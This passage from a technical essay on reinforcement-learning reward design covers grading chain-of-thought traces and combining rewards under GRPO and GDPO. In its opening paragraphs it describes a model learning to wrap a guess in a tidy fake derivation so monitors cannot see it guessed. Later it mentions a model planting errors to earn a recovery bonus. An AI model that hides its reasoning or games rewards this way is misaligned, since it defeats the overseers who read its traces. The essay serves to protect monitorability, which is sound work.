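Grading the reasoning can do harm even when the grader is accurate. Suppose a model gets stuck on the counting question and writes that it isn't sure about the overlap, so it will guess 41. A grader that penalizes guessing scores this below a tidy derivation. The model can raise its score by learning to work out the answer, or by still guessing and writing a tidy derivation around the guess. In the second case, the trace no longer shows readers that the model guessed.

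This matters most to people who monitor traces for signs of deception or reward hacking. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists withholding the chain of thought from automated graders among its practices.

Studies cited in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that traces are already an imperfect record of a model's reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found traces more informative on hard questions than on easy ones, so training that distorted them would do the most damage on hard questions. Tiwari and colleagues' second model is an extreme case, because its trace ended up containing no reasoning.

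A developer can instead score only what the model gives the user, not its reasoning. This works well for calibration, where the reward needs only the stated percentage. A judge can check citations in the final answer against their sources, and an expert's rubric can require the final report to discuss an alternative drug. For recovery, the developer can plant an error in the task and score whether the final answer is correct. The sound and lucky traces would still get the same score if the model gave only the number 41. If the task is to write a solution for the reader, as with the proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the grader can examine that solution without seeing the reasoning behind it.

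Hiding the trace from the grader only partly protects it from the grader's influence. When a confident report earns a high score, GRPO normally also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. If the grader gives lower scores to reports that admit a guess, training will tend to favor traces that never mention guessing. A developer can apply the report's reward only to the report's own tokens, much as SCoRe credited each attempt separately. Even then, habits learned in one part may carry over to the other because the same network writes both.

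### Adding several rewards together

A developer who wants all four qualities has to combine several scores, usually by adding them and applying GRPO to the total. In an extension of the earlier example, a company report misprints revenue of $4.7 million as $4.1 million, and a second document corrects the error. A model gives four responses, and each can earn 1 point for a correct figure and 1 point for a citation that supports it.

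| Response | Correct | Supported | Total | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.7 million, citing the correction | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| $4.7 million from memory, with a false citation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $4.1 million, citing the report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $5.3 million, invented | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The second and third responses fail in opposite ways but receive the same GRPO advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that this holds in general, because GRPO on a summed reward depends only on the total.

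The scale of the rewards also matters. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the standard deviation of a total depends on the size of each reward and on how the rewards vary together. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an uncorrelated rubric score has a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of their total is about 3.04. After division by that standard deviation, a right answer gains 1/3.04 = 0.33 over a wrong one, compared with 1/0.5 = 2 when correctness is the only reward.

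*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward separately within the group, then adding the results. This removes the problem of scale. It also distinguishes better between responses that satisfy different numbers of rewards. If a group has two responses and one satisfies neither of two rewards, the other can get twice the push for satisfying both as for satisfying one. Under GRPO, it gets the same push either way. In tests on AIME problems, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO while keeping more responses short. The paper's tests combined correctness with format, length and bugs in code, which a program can measure, and didn't involve judged reasoning.

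GDPO doesn't reliably distinguish between responses with opposite failings. In the table above, the second response gets +1 for correctness and −1 for support, and the third gets the reverse, so both still end up with 0. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would produce nonzero pushes for three responses, two of which satisfy only the first reward and one only the second, but with equal weights their formula gives zero for all three.

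When the rewards differ in difficulty, GDPO breaks the tie in favor of the response that earns the rarer reward in the group. Suppose five of ten responses are correct and only one, a wrong answer, has proper support. The supported wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and +3 for support, a total of +2. Each correct response gets +1 for correctness and −0.33 for support, a total of +0.67, so the optimizer pushes hardest toward the supported wrong answer. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

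Developers can set the weights, but Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes the easier reward whatever its weight. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. If support counts only when the figure is correct, the four responses above earn 2, 1, 0 and 0, so a correct but unsupported figure no longer ties with a wrong but supported one. Zhang and colleagues' search agents needed the same condition. A recovery bonus would still need a separate safeguard to keep the model from planting errors in order to correct them.

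Normalizing correctness and the Brier score separately would be a mistake, because RLCR discourages deliberate errors only if correctness counts at least as much as the Brier score. For the five traces on the counting question, the standard deviation is 0.49 for correctness and 0.38 for the Brier score. Dividing each by its own standard deviation would give correctness only 0.38/0.49 = 0.78 of the weight of the Brier score, and this ratio would change from one group to the next. A developer who adds rewards for evidence or domain knowledge should therefore keep correctness and the Brier score together as one reward, and not divide that reward by its standard deviation.
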